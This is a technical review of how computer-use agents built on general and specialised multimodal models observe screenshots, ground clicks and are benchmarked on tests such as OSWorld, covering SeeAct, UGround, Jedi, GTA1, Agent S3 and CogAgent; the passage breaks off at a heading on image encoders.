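# General and specialised models behind computer-use agents: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen-VL, UI-TARS and CogAgent

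## How a model operates a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by observing a computer's screen and operating its mouse and keyboard, sometimes also using code or other tools. The user requests a task in ordinary language, such as changing a browser setting or copying figures from a folder of receipts into a spreadsheet, and the agent works through the same windows, buttons and menus that a person would, known as the graphical user interface (GUI). The agent is built around a multimodal model, a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs text. Because the model only outputs text, it cannot move the mouse itself. A surrounding program, the harness, takes screenshots, passes them to the model and turns its replies, such as "click" with a position, into real clicks and keystrokes.

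Operating a computer through its screen is indirect. Some programs also accept commands through a command line or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software control them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) favours these wherever they exist and are stable, because they respond faster and report more clearly whether a command worked. But a great deal of software in finance, healthcare and industry has neither. Companies have long automated such software with scripts that replay recorded clicks. These scripts break when a button moves, whereas a multimodal model can find the button in its new place.

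### One task, step by step

"Do Not Track" is a setting in Google's Chrome browser that attaches to web traffic a request not to collect the visitor's browsing data. Turning it on is a stock test for agents: in *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a set of tasks for Windows computers, the user wants the agent to "enable the 'Do Not Track' feature in Chrome". Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, reproduce Google's own directions for it, which lead through four menus and pages to a switch. A successful run could look like this, with thoughts made up for the purpose:

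| Step | Screenshot | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chrome with an empty tab | The settings sit behind the three-dot menu | Click the menu at the top right |
| 2 | The open menu | "Settings" is near the bottom | Click "Settings" |
| 3 | The settings page | Tracking is a privacy matter | Click "Privacy and security" |
| 4 | The privacy page | The switch may be with the cookie options | Click "Third-party cookies" |
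| 5 | Cookie options and a "Do not track" switch, off | This is the one | Click the switch |
| 6 | The same page, switch on | Nothing remains to do | Finish |

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, write such a run as a sequence:

(instruction, (o₁, t₁, a₁), (o₂, t₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, tₙ, aₙ))

Here o is an observation (the screenshot), t a thought (a short piece of written reasoning) and a an action. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory; a run that produces one in a live environment is a rollout. At step n the model generates the next thought and action from the instruction, the current screenshot and some of what came before:

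P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, t₁, a₁, …, tₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, the last few screenshots, oₙ)

A model receives only the last few screenshots, because images quickly fill its limited input. Qin and colleagues keep every earlier thought and action as text and drop the older screenshots. Nguyen and colleagues keep all the actions, the thoughts from the five most recent steps and at most five screenshots. When they left out the old thoughts, the success rates of two models changed by less than half a percentage point, well within random variation. A list of past actions and a few screenshots apparently contain most of the information needed for the next step, at least on short tasks.

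An agent takes a new screenshot after every click, even when the route is known in advance, because the screen shows only part of the computer's state. Hu and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine has a full state s (memory, files, network connections), the agent receives an observation o that depends on s, and each action moves the machine to a new state, with some chance involved. A page may still be loading, or a confirmation box may have opened over the switch. An agent that made all five clicks without checking the screen could not detect either problem.

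### Actions and coordinates

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the field's most widely used desktop test, allows every mouse and keyboard action: moving the pointer, clicking with either button, dragging, scrolling, typing text, and pressing or holding keys, including key combinations ("hotkeys") such as Ctrl+C. It also lets the agent use WAIT to let time pass, DONE to declare the task finished, and FAIL to declare it impossible. Some action spaces, including that of UI-TARS, also let the agent call on the user, for example when a login is needed.

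The model returns its chosen action as text or structured data, and the harness carries it out. In a recipe for developers, OpenAI describes code that translates the returned actions into operating system input events. Designers can also give the model actions that do more in one step. The agent of Nguyen and colleagues has an action that fills up to thirty spreadsheet cells at once, which would take many turns for an agent limited to raw clicks and typing. Two agents with the same step limit may therefore need different numbers of steps for the same task.

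A click needs a position. Suppose the centre of the "Do not track" switch lies 1,440 pixels from the left edge and 270 from the top of a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. Dividing each number by the size of the screen in that direction gives a normalised coordinate:

(1440 ÷ 1920, 270 ÷ 1080) = (0.75, 0.25)

The harness multiplies these fractions by the screen's width and height to get pixels. On a 2,560 by 1,440 screen the same pair means (1920, 360), so a model can learn from screens of many sizes without a separate numbering for each. Other datasets and tests use different conventions. *Lite.OSWorld v1*, a collection of trajectories by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that includes reworded versions of the "Do Not Track" task, gives positions as whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, which would put the switch at (750, 250). *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work, uses plain pixels and fixes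 the screen at 1920 by 1080. Confusing two conventions sends every click to the wrong place, however good the model is. Normalising also doesn't help when a program rearranges its layout on a larger screen, because the switch then sits at a different fraction of the width.

A model has little margin for error when it clicks. A day in an online calendar may be a square 24 pixels across. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, a click aimed at the square's centre misses if it lands more than 12 pixels to the left or right, which is about 0.6% of the screen's width.

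### What the model has to supply

Perception, the first step, is recognising that a small grey shape is a switch and that it is off. Grounding is converting a description, "the Do not track switch", into the point (0.75, 0.25). Planning is deciding what to do next, and in this task it depends on knowing that the switch is under "Third-party cookies", which few people would guess. Memory hardly matters over six steps, but it matters a great deal when the agent must type into a spreadsheet a figure it saw in a receipt twenty screenshots ago. Qin and colleagues distinguish this short-term memory from long-term memory, which in a trained model consists of habits and facts stored in its parameters.

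These abilities fail separately, and an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives some idea of how much each contributes to failure. They paired several versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, as planners, with one fixed grounding model that handled the clicking, and then gave the planner a written tutorial for each task. With 15 steps allowed, the tutorials raised the success rate of the smallest planner (8 billion parameters) from 29.0 to 40.6 per cent, but that of a newer and stronger planner (27 billion) only from 57.4 to 60.7 per cent. Because the grounding model stayed the same, this suggests that much of what the small planner lacked was knowledge of procedures. That is not certain, because the tutorials also name the labels on buttons, which makes the buttons easier to describe and find. Google's Gemini also wrote more than two thirds of the tutorials after being shown the opening screenshot,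 so they included some of a stronger model's planning.

A model must be able to recover from errors to complete long tasks reliably, and short demonstrations may not show whether it can. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, cannot repair mistakes, and the steps are independent, it completes a six-step task about 74 per cent of the time and a fifty-step task about 8 per cent of the time. To complete the fifty-step task 95 per cent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues found that models in 2024 repeated the same action and strayed from the task when an unexpected window appeared. A subtler form of the problem remains in 2026. Even when Nguyen and colleagues showed a model real screenshots of what each candidate action would lead to before it chose one, it often failed to recognise progress or to see that the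 task was complete.

### What the model gets to see

A screenshot is one of three common inputs. The second is the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on screen that the operating system or browser provides, originally for screen readers and other assistive software. The third, available only for web pages, is the page's code, either the HTML or the Document Object Model (DOM), the structure the browser builds from it. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents, shows one wiki page in all three forms. A link that appears as the word "Home" in the screenshot is a single line in the accessibility tree, with the role "link", the name "Home" and a note that it is clickable. In the code, it is one tag among many, with an address and other attributes.

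Page code is complete but long. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes over 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. With the tree, the model also doesn't need to give coordinates, because it can name element 39 and the harness will find it. But trees can also be long. The longer version of *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) reports that the raw tree of a desktop ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so Xie and colleagues filtered it down to the tag, name, text, position and size of the elements that mattered.

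The bigger problem with the tree is missing information. A button that shows only an icon has a name in the tree only if a developer wrote one, and often nobody did. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) counted descriptions in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks that researchers use for training and testing. About 43 per cent of the elements that needed a description had none. Among input controls, such as text fields and checkboxes, the figure was 73 per cent. Some of the unnamed images are probably decorative, and the icons people tapped in the recorded tasks were nine percentage points more likely to have descriptions than their neighbours, so the loss to an agent is smaller than the raw count suggests, though still large. Trees can also be wrong or out of date, as *Tactile* (2026), which presents an agent system built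 on accessibility data, acknowledges. Programs such as Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their content on a canvas, so almost none of that content appears in the tree.

Screenshots have none of these gaps because they show everything a sighted user can see, including colour, greyed-out buttons and the box that covers the page. But they don't show anything below the edge of the window or label where one element ends and the next begins, so the model has to do all the grounding itself. One remedy is set-of-marks prompting, in which software draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and the model answers with a number. This works when there are few boxes, but Vardanyan, who runs a company that makes a browser agent, notes that on a calendar full of small squares the labels overlap and become unreadable. He combines the tree with occasional screenshots.

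The models of 2024 often needed a text description of the screen as well as a screenshot. On OSWorld, OpenAI's GPT-4V completed 5.3 per cent of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2 per cent with the accessibility tree added, although an early Gemini model did worse with the extra text. Practice has since moved towards using screenshots alone, but it still varies. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main protocol because trees differ too much in coverage and noise between platforms. *DSAgentBench*, from the same year, supplies both in its main experiments because the tree makes clicks more precise. Scores from the two kinds of test measure different things, since an agent given the tree has to do less of the grounding itself.

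### Three ways to obtain an agent

The maintainers of the *OSWorld* benchmark sort agents into three classes on its official site. A general model has broad abilities, including conversation and coding, and can use a computer when prompted to. A specialised model is trained specifically as a computer-use agent, and its developers make no claims about its other abilities. An agentic framework runs one or more models of either kind in a fixed workflow. Often a GPT model is the planner, which decides what to do, and a task-specific model is the grounder, which finds where to do it. In the system of Nguyen and colleagues, for example, the planner writes "click(the red button)" and the grounder converts this to "click(731, 244)".

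The framework is the quickest route because its planner needs no training, and developers can swap in a better planner as soon as one appears. Qin and colleagues object that people must write the workflow by hand and revise it as software changes, that an error in any module can derail the rest, and that the system doesn't learn from its own experience. They favour a native agent model, a single model trained to go from screenshots to actions with no separate planner or grounder. They were building one, so they list more of the framework's faults than its merits, but they acknowledge that training data for a native model is harder to get. A grounder can learn from screenshots with labelled buttons, which software can produce in bulk, while a native model needs whole trajectories that connect seeing, reasoning and acting coherently, and hardly anyone had recorded those.

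A native model, which goes from screenshot to action by itself, can be either specialised or general. UI-TARS, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and CogAgent, an earlier model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, are native and specialised. Anthropic's Claude is also native, but it is a general model that Anthropic has trained in this skill alongside many others. This fits the site's definition of a general model, which concerns what else the model can do. A skill that a prompt "brings out" may be there by accident or because of a great deal of deliberate training. Alibaba's Qwen-VL models are harder to classify, since other developers use them both as planners inside frameworks and as the starting point for specialised models.

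### How the tests work

The simplest tests measure only grounding. In ScreenSpot, the model receives a screenshot from a phone, desktop or website, along with an instruction, and returns a point. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the box around the target. If the box around the "Do not track" switch runs from 258 to 282 pixels below the top of the screen, a click at 270 passes and a click at 290 fails. ScreenSpot-Pro applies the same rule to high-resolution screens from professional desktop software. Offline next-action tests also require the model to choose an action. AndroidControl and Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, supply the instruction, the earlier actions and the current screen, and the model must predict what the human demonstrator did next, often including the text typed or the direction of scrolling. These tests are easy to run and repeat because they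 don't need live apps or websites, but they can mark a good action wrong. An agent that typed "do not track" into the search box of Chrome's settings page could well reach the switch sooner than the demonstrator, but its action would be marked wrong because it didn't match the demonstrator's.

Live tests run the agent on working software and check the result. WebArena has 812 tasks on realistic websites, generated from 241 templates. AndroidWorld is a similar test on Android phones, and OSWorld has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop with a browser, an office suite, an image editor and other common programs. Each OSWorld task starts from a prepared state and ends with a program that inspects the machine. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the program fetches the browser's cookies and checks whether any from amazon.com remain, regardless of how the agent tried to delete them. Thirty of the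 tasks are impossible, and the correct answer to those is FAIL. Computer science students who did not know the software completed about 72 per cent of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a revised edition in July 2025, after a team of about ten had worked through more than 300 reports of faulty tasks and checkers. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which leaves 361. Every run also has a step budget, the maximum number of turns, which affects the score. Without tutorials, the strongest planner that Nguyen and colleagues tested completed 57.4 per cent of their 360 tasks in 15 steps and 65.7 per cent in 50.

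## GPT-4o and later general models with a separate clicking module

GPT-4V, the 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and its 2024 successor GPT-4o could suggest a sensible next step from a screenshot, but neither could reliably give the position to click. Developers therefore kept the general model as the planner and used separate software for the clicking. At first this software read the page's code, and later it was a small model trained only for that task.

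### Knowing what to do but not where to click

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, measured the two abilities separately. Their web agent, SeeAct, shows GPT-4V a screenshot, the task and the earlier actions. GPT-4V describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a car rental site, and a second stage matches the description to an element of the page. In one set of runs, a human annotator read the description and picked the element that GPT-4V meant. In the best automatic version, a small ranking model selected 50 candidates from the page's code, and GPT-4V chose among them in groups of 17.

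On 90 tasks on live websites, SeeAct completed 46 (51.1 per cent) with human matching and 34 (37.8 per cent) with automatic matching. GPT-4 without images completed 13.3 per cent. The gap between human and automatic matching was wider on stored pages, where Zheng and colleagues scored single steps. There, 62 to 65 per cent of steps succeeded with human matching and 33 to 42 per cent with automatic matching. The gap on live sites also grew with task length, as one would expect if a wrong click spoils later steps.

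These figures probably understate how badly GPT-4V clicked. The automatic version had a list of elements from the page's code, so GPT-4V never had to produce a position. A small bias runs the other way, since a person can often guess what a vague description refers to. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScreenSpot, a test that provides no element list, and reports that GPT-4V hit the target 16.2 per cent of the time. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 18.3 per cent for GPT-4o. At that rate, if clicks were independent, an agent would land three clicks in a row about 0.6 per cent of the time.

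Cheng and colleagues attribute the weakness to the difference between photographs and screens. Vision-language models had learned to locate objects in ordinary pictures, while screens are packed with text and small icons. Coordinates are also hard for a language model to produce, because it writes the digits one after another like any other text and, unless it has trained on many screens with known positions, has learned little about how they correspond to places in the image. This explanation is partly conjecture because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4V's training data, but an experiment with Alibaba's open Qwen-VL is consistent with it. Qwen-VL hit 5.2 per cent of ScreenSpot's targets before Cheng and colleagues trained it on screens and 53.4 per cent afterwards.

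### Numbers drawn on the screenshot

One way to avoid the problem without training is Set-of-Mark prompting, which replaces coordinates with numbered marks. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for photographs. A segmentation model first divides the image into regions. A placement routine then works from the smallest region to the largest, leaves out any area that a smaller region already covers, and puts each number at the point farthest from the region's edge. If a region is too small to hold its number, the routine moves the number slightly to one side.

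On a sample of 177 objects in photographs, GPT-4V found the right object 25.7 per cent of the time when it had to give coordinates and 86.4 per cent when it could name a mark. So it could usually identify the object described, and failed mainly at giving its position. Yang and colleagues found that two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the marks.

Numbered boxes worked much less well on web pages than on photographs. When Zheng and colleagues drew them on the screenshots in SeeAct, only 14 to 24 per cent of steps succeeded, well below the result with a written list of candidates. They then examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right element but returned the wrong label. In 54 of them, the element had no usable mark, and GPT-4V made up a label instead of answering that none applied. In the other 46, it attached the wrong label to the right element.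 A more complete set of boxes might have prevented many of these errors. But the boxes usually come from the page's code or the accessibility tree, and both have the gaps that make screenshots attractive.

### Two models, one sentence between them

The alternative is to use a second model that converts a description directly into a point on the screen. For example, when the agent is on the page with the "Do not track" switch, the planner receives the user's task, the earlier actions and the current screenshot, and writes an instruction such as "click the grey switch to the right of 'Do not track'". The harness passes this instruction and the same screenshot to the grounding model, which returns a position such as (0.75, 0.25). The harness clicks there, takes a new screenshot and returns to the planner. It skips the grounding model for key presses because they need no position. SeeAct-V, Gou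 and colleagues' version of SeeAct based on this design, always clicks before typing so that the text goes into the right field.

In the simplest form of the design, the grounding model doesn't need information about the task, the earlier steps or why the switch matters, so a small model is enough.

Gou and colleagues also defend the division on principle, against the single models that Qin and colleagues favour. There are over a billion websites, many with odd icons, jargon and layouts of their own, and they doubt that any single model will cover them all. A separate grounding model can be trained on a new kind of software without retraining the planner. Their argument about the number of websites is probably weaker than the practical advantage of being able to swap planners, since a large general model is also trained on more websites than a small one.

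### SeeClick and UGround

Later models followed the approach of SeeClick, from January 2024. Cheng and colleagues took about 300,000 web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, because a page's code gives both the text of an element and its exact place on the screen. They collected elements with visible text or a "title" attribute, the short description that appears when the pointer rests on an icon. Together with existing data from phone screens and some general image conversations, these made about a million examples. The model was trained to answer questions about where to click in ordinary text, such as "click (0.49, 0.40)". It had 9.6 billion parameters and took images of only 448 by 448 pixels, and it still found only 30 per cent of the icons on desktop screens.

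UGround came nine months later, with descriptions closer to what a planner would write. People refer to a button by its look ("hollow heart"), its place ("below the shirt") or its function ("add to favourites"), and Gou and colleagues wanted descriptions of all three kinds. For many elements, an open vision-language model wrote a description from the cropped image and the element's attributes in the page's code, and a second model shortened it. Hand-written rules added positions relative to neighbouring elements. The full collection covered 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots, and this process produced nine tenths of it.

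The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.3 per cent on ScreenSpot, and 81.4 per cent when GPT-4o first rewrote the test's instructions as descriptions. It found 63.6 per cent of desktop icons in the original test, although it had not trained on any desktop screenshots. Both the training data and the model design contributed to its lead over SeeClick. When Gou and colleagues trained SeeClick's own base model on their web data, it beat SeeClick by 10.1 percentage points, and switching to their own design added another 14.5. Higher resolution explains perhaps a third of that second gain, since the new design lost only 4.7 points when restricted to 448 by 448 pixels.

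Once clicking improved, the planner became the main source of failure. Gou and colleagues sampled failed cases from three tests, 60 from each part, and sorted them into planning errors and grounding errors. In a planning error the description was wrong, and in a grounding error the description was right but the click missed. Planning errors dominated in every test. Most often, GPT-4o accurately described the wrong element. Sometimes it described an element that did not exist, or was too vague for even a person to find the target. The grounding errors came largely from unusual icons, such as the two cartoon people that stand for contacts in Microsoft Outlook.

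### Jedi and GTA1

Web pages contain few sliders, spreadsheet cells or toolbars from professional software. To fill that gap, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, built Jedi, a dataset of 4 million synthetic examples covering icons, components and whole layouts. They took icons from code repositories and from the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu software. For components such as sliders, they had language models write variations on the example code of standard interface libraries, then rendered the code to get images and exact positions. The layouts came from design templates and screenshots of real applications. They then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which took 20 and 30 hours respectively on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

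Some of those screenshots came from earlier agents' runs on OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena, the two benchmarks Xie and colleagues then used to test the complete agent. The grounding model learned positions on the screen from this data, not how to solve the tasks, but it still had an advantage on familiar-looking screens that it would not have on a stranger's computer.

On the original OSWorld, GPT-4o completed 5.0 per cent of tasks alone and 27.0 per cent with Jedi-7B and 100 steps. The size of the grounding model made little difference. With 15 steps, the 3-billion-parameter version reached 22.4 per cent and the 7-billion version 22.7. To teach the model to reject impossible requests, Xie and colleagues made over 2.6 million examples that paired an instruction with an unrelated screenshot. Jedi-7B still rejected only 7.4 per cent of the impossible instructions in their grounding test, and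 such a model usually clicks somewhere even when the button described by the planner isn't on the screen.

Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025), in *GTA1*, changed the training method. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the centre of a button and penalises every other answer, although a click anywhere on the button works. GTA1 instead learns by reinforcement. For each screenshot and instruction the model proposes N positions, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if it falls inside the button's box and 0 if it does not. The training then compares each proposal with the others in its group:

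Aₙ = (rₙ − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

If two of eight proposals hit, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each hit gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. The update makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely, with a limit on how much it can change the model. When all eight hit or all eight miss, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

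The reward depends on accurate boxes, so Savarese and colleagues ran a separate detector over the screenshots and discarded examples whose recorded box overlapped too little with any element it found. They also dropped the written reasoning that similar methods require before an answer. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the test with high-resolution professional software, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.1 per cent with the click reward alone and 46.9 per cent when training also required reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter version of GTA1 reached 63.6 per cent. GPT-4o hit 1.3 per cent of the text targets and none of the icons.

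GTA1 also changes the planning. Some clicks cannot be undone, so the agent cannot rely on trying one route, then going back to try another. Instead, the planner proposes several candidate actions at each step, eight in the main setting. A judge, which may be the same model as the planner, picks one based on the task and the current screen. The grounding model then finds the position for the chosen action, and the harness carries it out. The planner can generate all the candidates at once, so this mainly adds computation rather than time.

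In *Seg2Click*, Wang and Huang (2026) train a separate 9-billion-parameter grounding model to mark the whole region where a click would work, instead of a single point. The model scores 92.1 per cent on ScreenSpot and 55.2 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, between the small and large versions of GTA1.

### What the clicking module adds

The best evidence on complete agents comes from official runs of OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official table as of August 2026, including several systems built on o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

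| Agent | 50 steps | 100 steps | Code actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 17.2% | 23.0% | No |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 50.6% | 51.0% | No |
| o3 with GTA1 | 48.6% | 53.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 27.0% | 29.3% | No |

With 100 steps, o3 with Jedi-7B scored 28 percentage points higher than o3 alone, completing about a hundred more tasks. With only 15 steps, it reached 42.4 per cent, nearly twice the score of o3 alone with 100. We would expect this if o3 usually chose the right action but spent most of its turns on clicks that missed. The planner matters almost as much, since replacing GPT-4o with o3 while keeping Jedi-7B adds 21.7 points.

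The 28-point gain should not all be credited to the clicking module. An agent that writes instructions for a second model needs a different prompt from one that writes its own coordinates, and the wording of that prompt may help or hurt planning. According to the *OSWorld* site, the maintainers run agent code supplied by developers or accept records from institutions they trust. Official scores are therefore based on the same tasks and checkers, but the agents may differ in their prompts, available actions and memory. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats the number of old screenshots an agent keeps as a separate form of computing power, alongside the step limit, and varies it from zero to eight. The comparison lacks a run in which o3 uses the same prompt as it does with Jedi but gives its own coordinates. Better clicking still probably accounts for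 most of the gain, because the gain is so large and because GPT-4o improved in the same way in a setup that Xie and colleagues deliberately kept free of other specialised components.

GTA1's further 2.1 points are hard to attribute to any one change, because its official run differs from Jedi's in the grounding model, the prompt, the sampling of candidates and the permission to use code. Each score in the table also comes from a single run, and at 50 steps Jedi-7B is ahead. Savarese and colleagues tested the sampling separately on the original OSWorld, where eight candidates scored 45.2 per cent and a single candidate 43.4. The difference is about seven tasks, little more than two runs of the same agent might differ by. Sampling may help weaker planners more. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 32 candidates and 15 steps beat a single candidate and 100 steps.

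Their other results suggest that better clicking had begun to bring smaller gains. The 32-billion-parameter grounding model beat the 7-billion-parameter one by 13.5 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, but when each was paired with o3 on OSWorld-Verified, the larger model scored only 55.4 per cent against 53.1. Replacing o3 with OpenAI's newer GPT-5 raised the OSWorld-Verified score by about eight points with either grounding model.

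### Code as an action

Some tasks need few clicks if the agent can write a program. A short script can rename two hundred files, for example, which an agent working through the screen would have to rename one by one. In CoAct-1, a 2025 system from Salesforce and two American universities, an orchestrator splits the task into parts and sends each part either to an agent that operates the screen or to one that writes code. The system combines three OpenAI models: the company's specialised computer-use model, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. CoAct-1 scored 59.9 per cent with 100 steps, while OpenAI's computer-use model scored 30.5 per cent alone. The difference reflects the two additional models and the division of labour as well as the use of code.

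Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner estimate in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. They changed one framework a piece at a time, with GPT-5 as the model. They started with Agent S2, in which a manager set subgoals and a worker carried them out.

| Version, with GPT-5 and 100 steps | Success | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, manager and worker | 48.8% | 74 | 39 minutes |
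| Worker only | 57.9% | 41 | 19 minutes |
| Worker with a coding agent (Agent S3) | 62.6% | 35 | 15 minutes |

Removing the manager, which developers had added to help earlier models, improved a later model's performance more than adding code did. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explain that recent models can keep track of a short plan by themselves, and that subgoals from a separate planner become outdated when the screen changes.

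In Agent S3, the main agent operates the screen and can also call a coding agent. The coding agent writes Python or shell commands, reads the output and any errors, and tries again within a fixed budget. It then returns a summary of what it did and a checklist so the main agent can check the result on the screen. The 4.7-point gain came with fewer model calls and less time, which suggests that scripts replaced long series of clicks.

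### Choosing among whole attempts

The same agent often completes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore run Agent S3 several times on copies of the task and use a judge to pick the best attempt. GTA1 chooses among single actions, so an early choice that looks sensible can commit the agent to a harder route. A judge that compares finished attempts can pick one that took an easier route from the start.

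The hard part is recognising the successful attempt without access to the benchmark's checker. A trajectory of up to a hundred screenshots is too long to compare with nine others, so a model first reduces each attempt to a "behaviour narrative". For each action, it compares the screenshots before and after and describes what changed. For clicks, the software marks the pointer's position on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged crop of the same spot from the second, which is taken three seconds later so that slow pages can load. This guards against a common error, in which the agent's click misses a button such as "Save" but the agent continues as if it had worked. The judge receives all the narratives, with the first and last screenshots of each attempt, and chooses one attempt in a single multiple-choice question.

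With GPT-5, Agent S3 averaged 62.6 per cent over ten single attempts, and choosing among ten attempts raised this to 69.9 per cent. The smaller GPT-5 Mini rose from 49.8 to 60.2 per cent. The gain depends heavily on how the attempt is chosen. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used an adapted version of WebJudge, an earlier method that marked each attempt separately from 1 to 5, ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini yielded only 50.4 per cent, hardly better than a single attempt. Five attempts each by GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave 72.6 per cent, just above the human score of 72.4.

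That comparison is a little unfair to the people because they had only one attempt. At 35 model calls per attempt, ten attempts take about 350 calls, not counting the narratives and the judging. The method also needs ten identical copies of the computer. This is easy with a benchmark's virtual machines but much harder with someone's live email account, where discarded attempts at sending a message would still send it.

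### Frameworks around stronger models

By 2026 the leading general models could click without a separate module, and there is good evidence that frameworks were no longer needed. Agent S3 improved when its designers removed a layer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 62.9 per cent in October 2025, level with a single attempt by Agent S3 using GPT-5. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5, also with no framework and no code, scored 86.0 per cent, higher than all but one of the frameworks on the leaderboard.

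That one was the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework with code actions, which led the board at 90.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 allows a closer comparison because it appears on the board both alone and in a framework. It scored 72.1 per cent alone in March 2026 and 81.5 per cent in May inside a framework from the company Pointer, again with code actions. This gain of 9.4 points is smaller than the 28 that came with Jedi-7B, but a stronger model has less room for improvement. Pointer's framework removed about 34 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's failures, and Jedi-7B removed about 36 per cent of o3's. This suggests that frameworks had not become less useful as models improved, although two pairs of runs are weak evidence of a trend.

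The roles of a framework's parts have probably changed, however. A model that completes 72 per cent of the tasks by itself cannot be missing most of its clicks. Code is the obvious candidate for the rest of Pointer's gain, since Sonnet 4.6 could not run any when it worked alone. In Agent S3, code added 4.7 points, about half of Pointer's gain, but the value of code depends on the model and the tasks, so that figure does not apply directly to Pointer. A model can also run code without a framework. Qwen-CUA, a single model trained by reinforcement learning on 40,000 checkable tasks, has a command line in some runs.

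The design of the framework also matters. Yutori lists Claude Opus 4.5 in four frameworks, at 100 steps and with one attempt per task. Agent S3 averaged 66.0 per cent over five runs, UiPath's Screen Agent scored 67.1, Lenovo's HIPPO 74.5 and VLAA-GUI, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, 76.3. The lowest and highest scorers both use code, so that cannot explain the ten-point gap between them. Yutori lists no score for Opus 4.5 alone, and it is quite possible that the two weaker frameworks added nothing to the model's own performance.

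The record score is even harder to interpret because the leaderboard does not name the model inside the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, so nobody can subtract that model's own score from the 90.2 per cent. The agent leads Fable 5 by 4.2 points, or about fifteen tasks, but each system was run only once, and at scores this high faults in the benchmark's checkers could matter. Frameworks may also make many more model calls within the same hundred steps, and their developers can adjust prompts to suit tasks that have been public since 2024. Model developers can also adapt to those tasks in training, so this last advantage may cancel out.

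To separate these influences, someone would have to run one model in all four combinations of with and without the framework and with and without code, repeating each several times and recording the computing power used. No model on the leaderboard has such a set of results. Until someone runs Sonnet 4.6 with only a plain command line, Pointer's 9.4 points can only be attributed to the code, prompts and workflow together.

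## CogAgent: a vision-language model rebuilt for screenshots

In December 2023, Hong, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI presented *CogAgent* (2023), a single open model trained both to choose the next action and to give its position. Some other developers were adding clicking modules to GPT-4V at the time. CogAgent was an early attempt at a problem that every screenshot-based agent has, which is that an image sharp enough to read takes a lot of computation to process. Later systems score far higher, and later base models have made CogAgent's most original part unnecessary. The Hy Vision Team, in *HyMobileAgent* (2026), a report on a phone agent, counts it among the earliest credible designs of its kind.

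### The cost of a sharp image

Many vision-language models of 2023 shrank every image to a small square, often 224 by 224 pixels. That is enough to recognise a dog in a photograph, but not to read small text in a screenshot. For example, a calendar day that is 24 pixels wide and high on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen shrinks to about 3 pixels wide and 5 high, which is too small to read. In a square of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels, it would be 14 wide and 25 high, which is legible.

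The difficulty with larger images is the number of tokens. An image encoder, the network that converts a picture into numbers for the language model, cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and each patch becomes one token:

224 by 224 pixels: (224 ÷ 14)² = 16² = 256 tokens

1,120 by 1,120 pixels: (1120 ÷ 14)² = 80² = 6,400 tokens

Language models use self-attention, which compares every token in the sequence with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence's length. An image with 25 times as many tokens needs 625 times as many comparisons on its own, or 81 times as many when each sequence also includes 512 text tokens.

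### Two encoders

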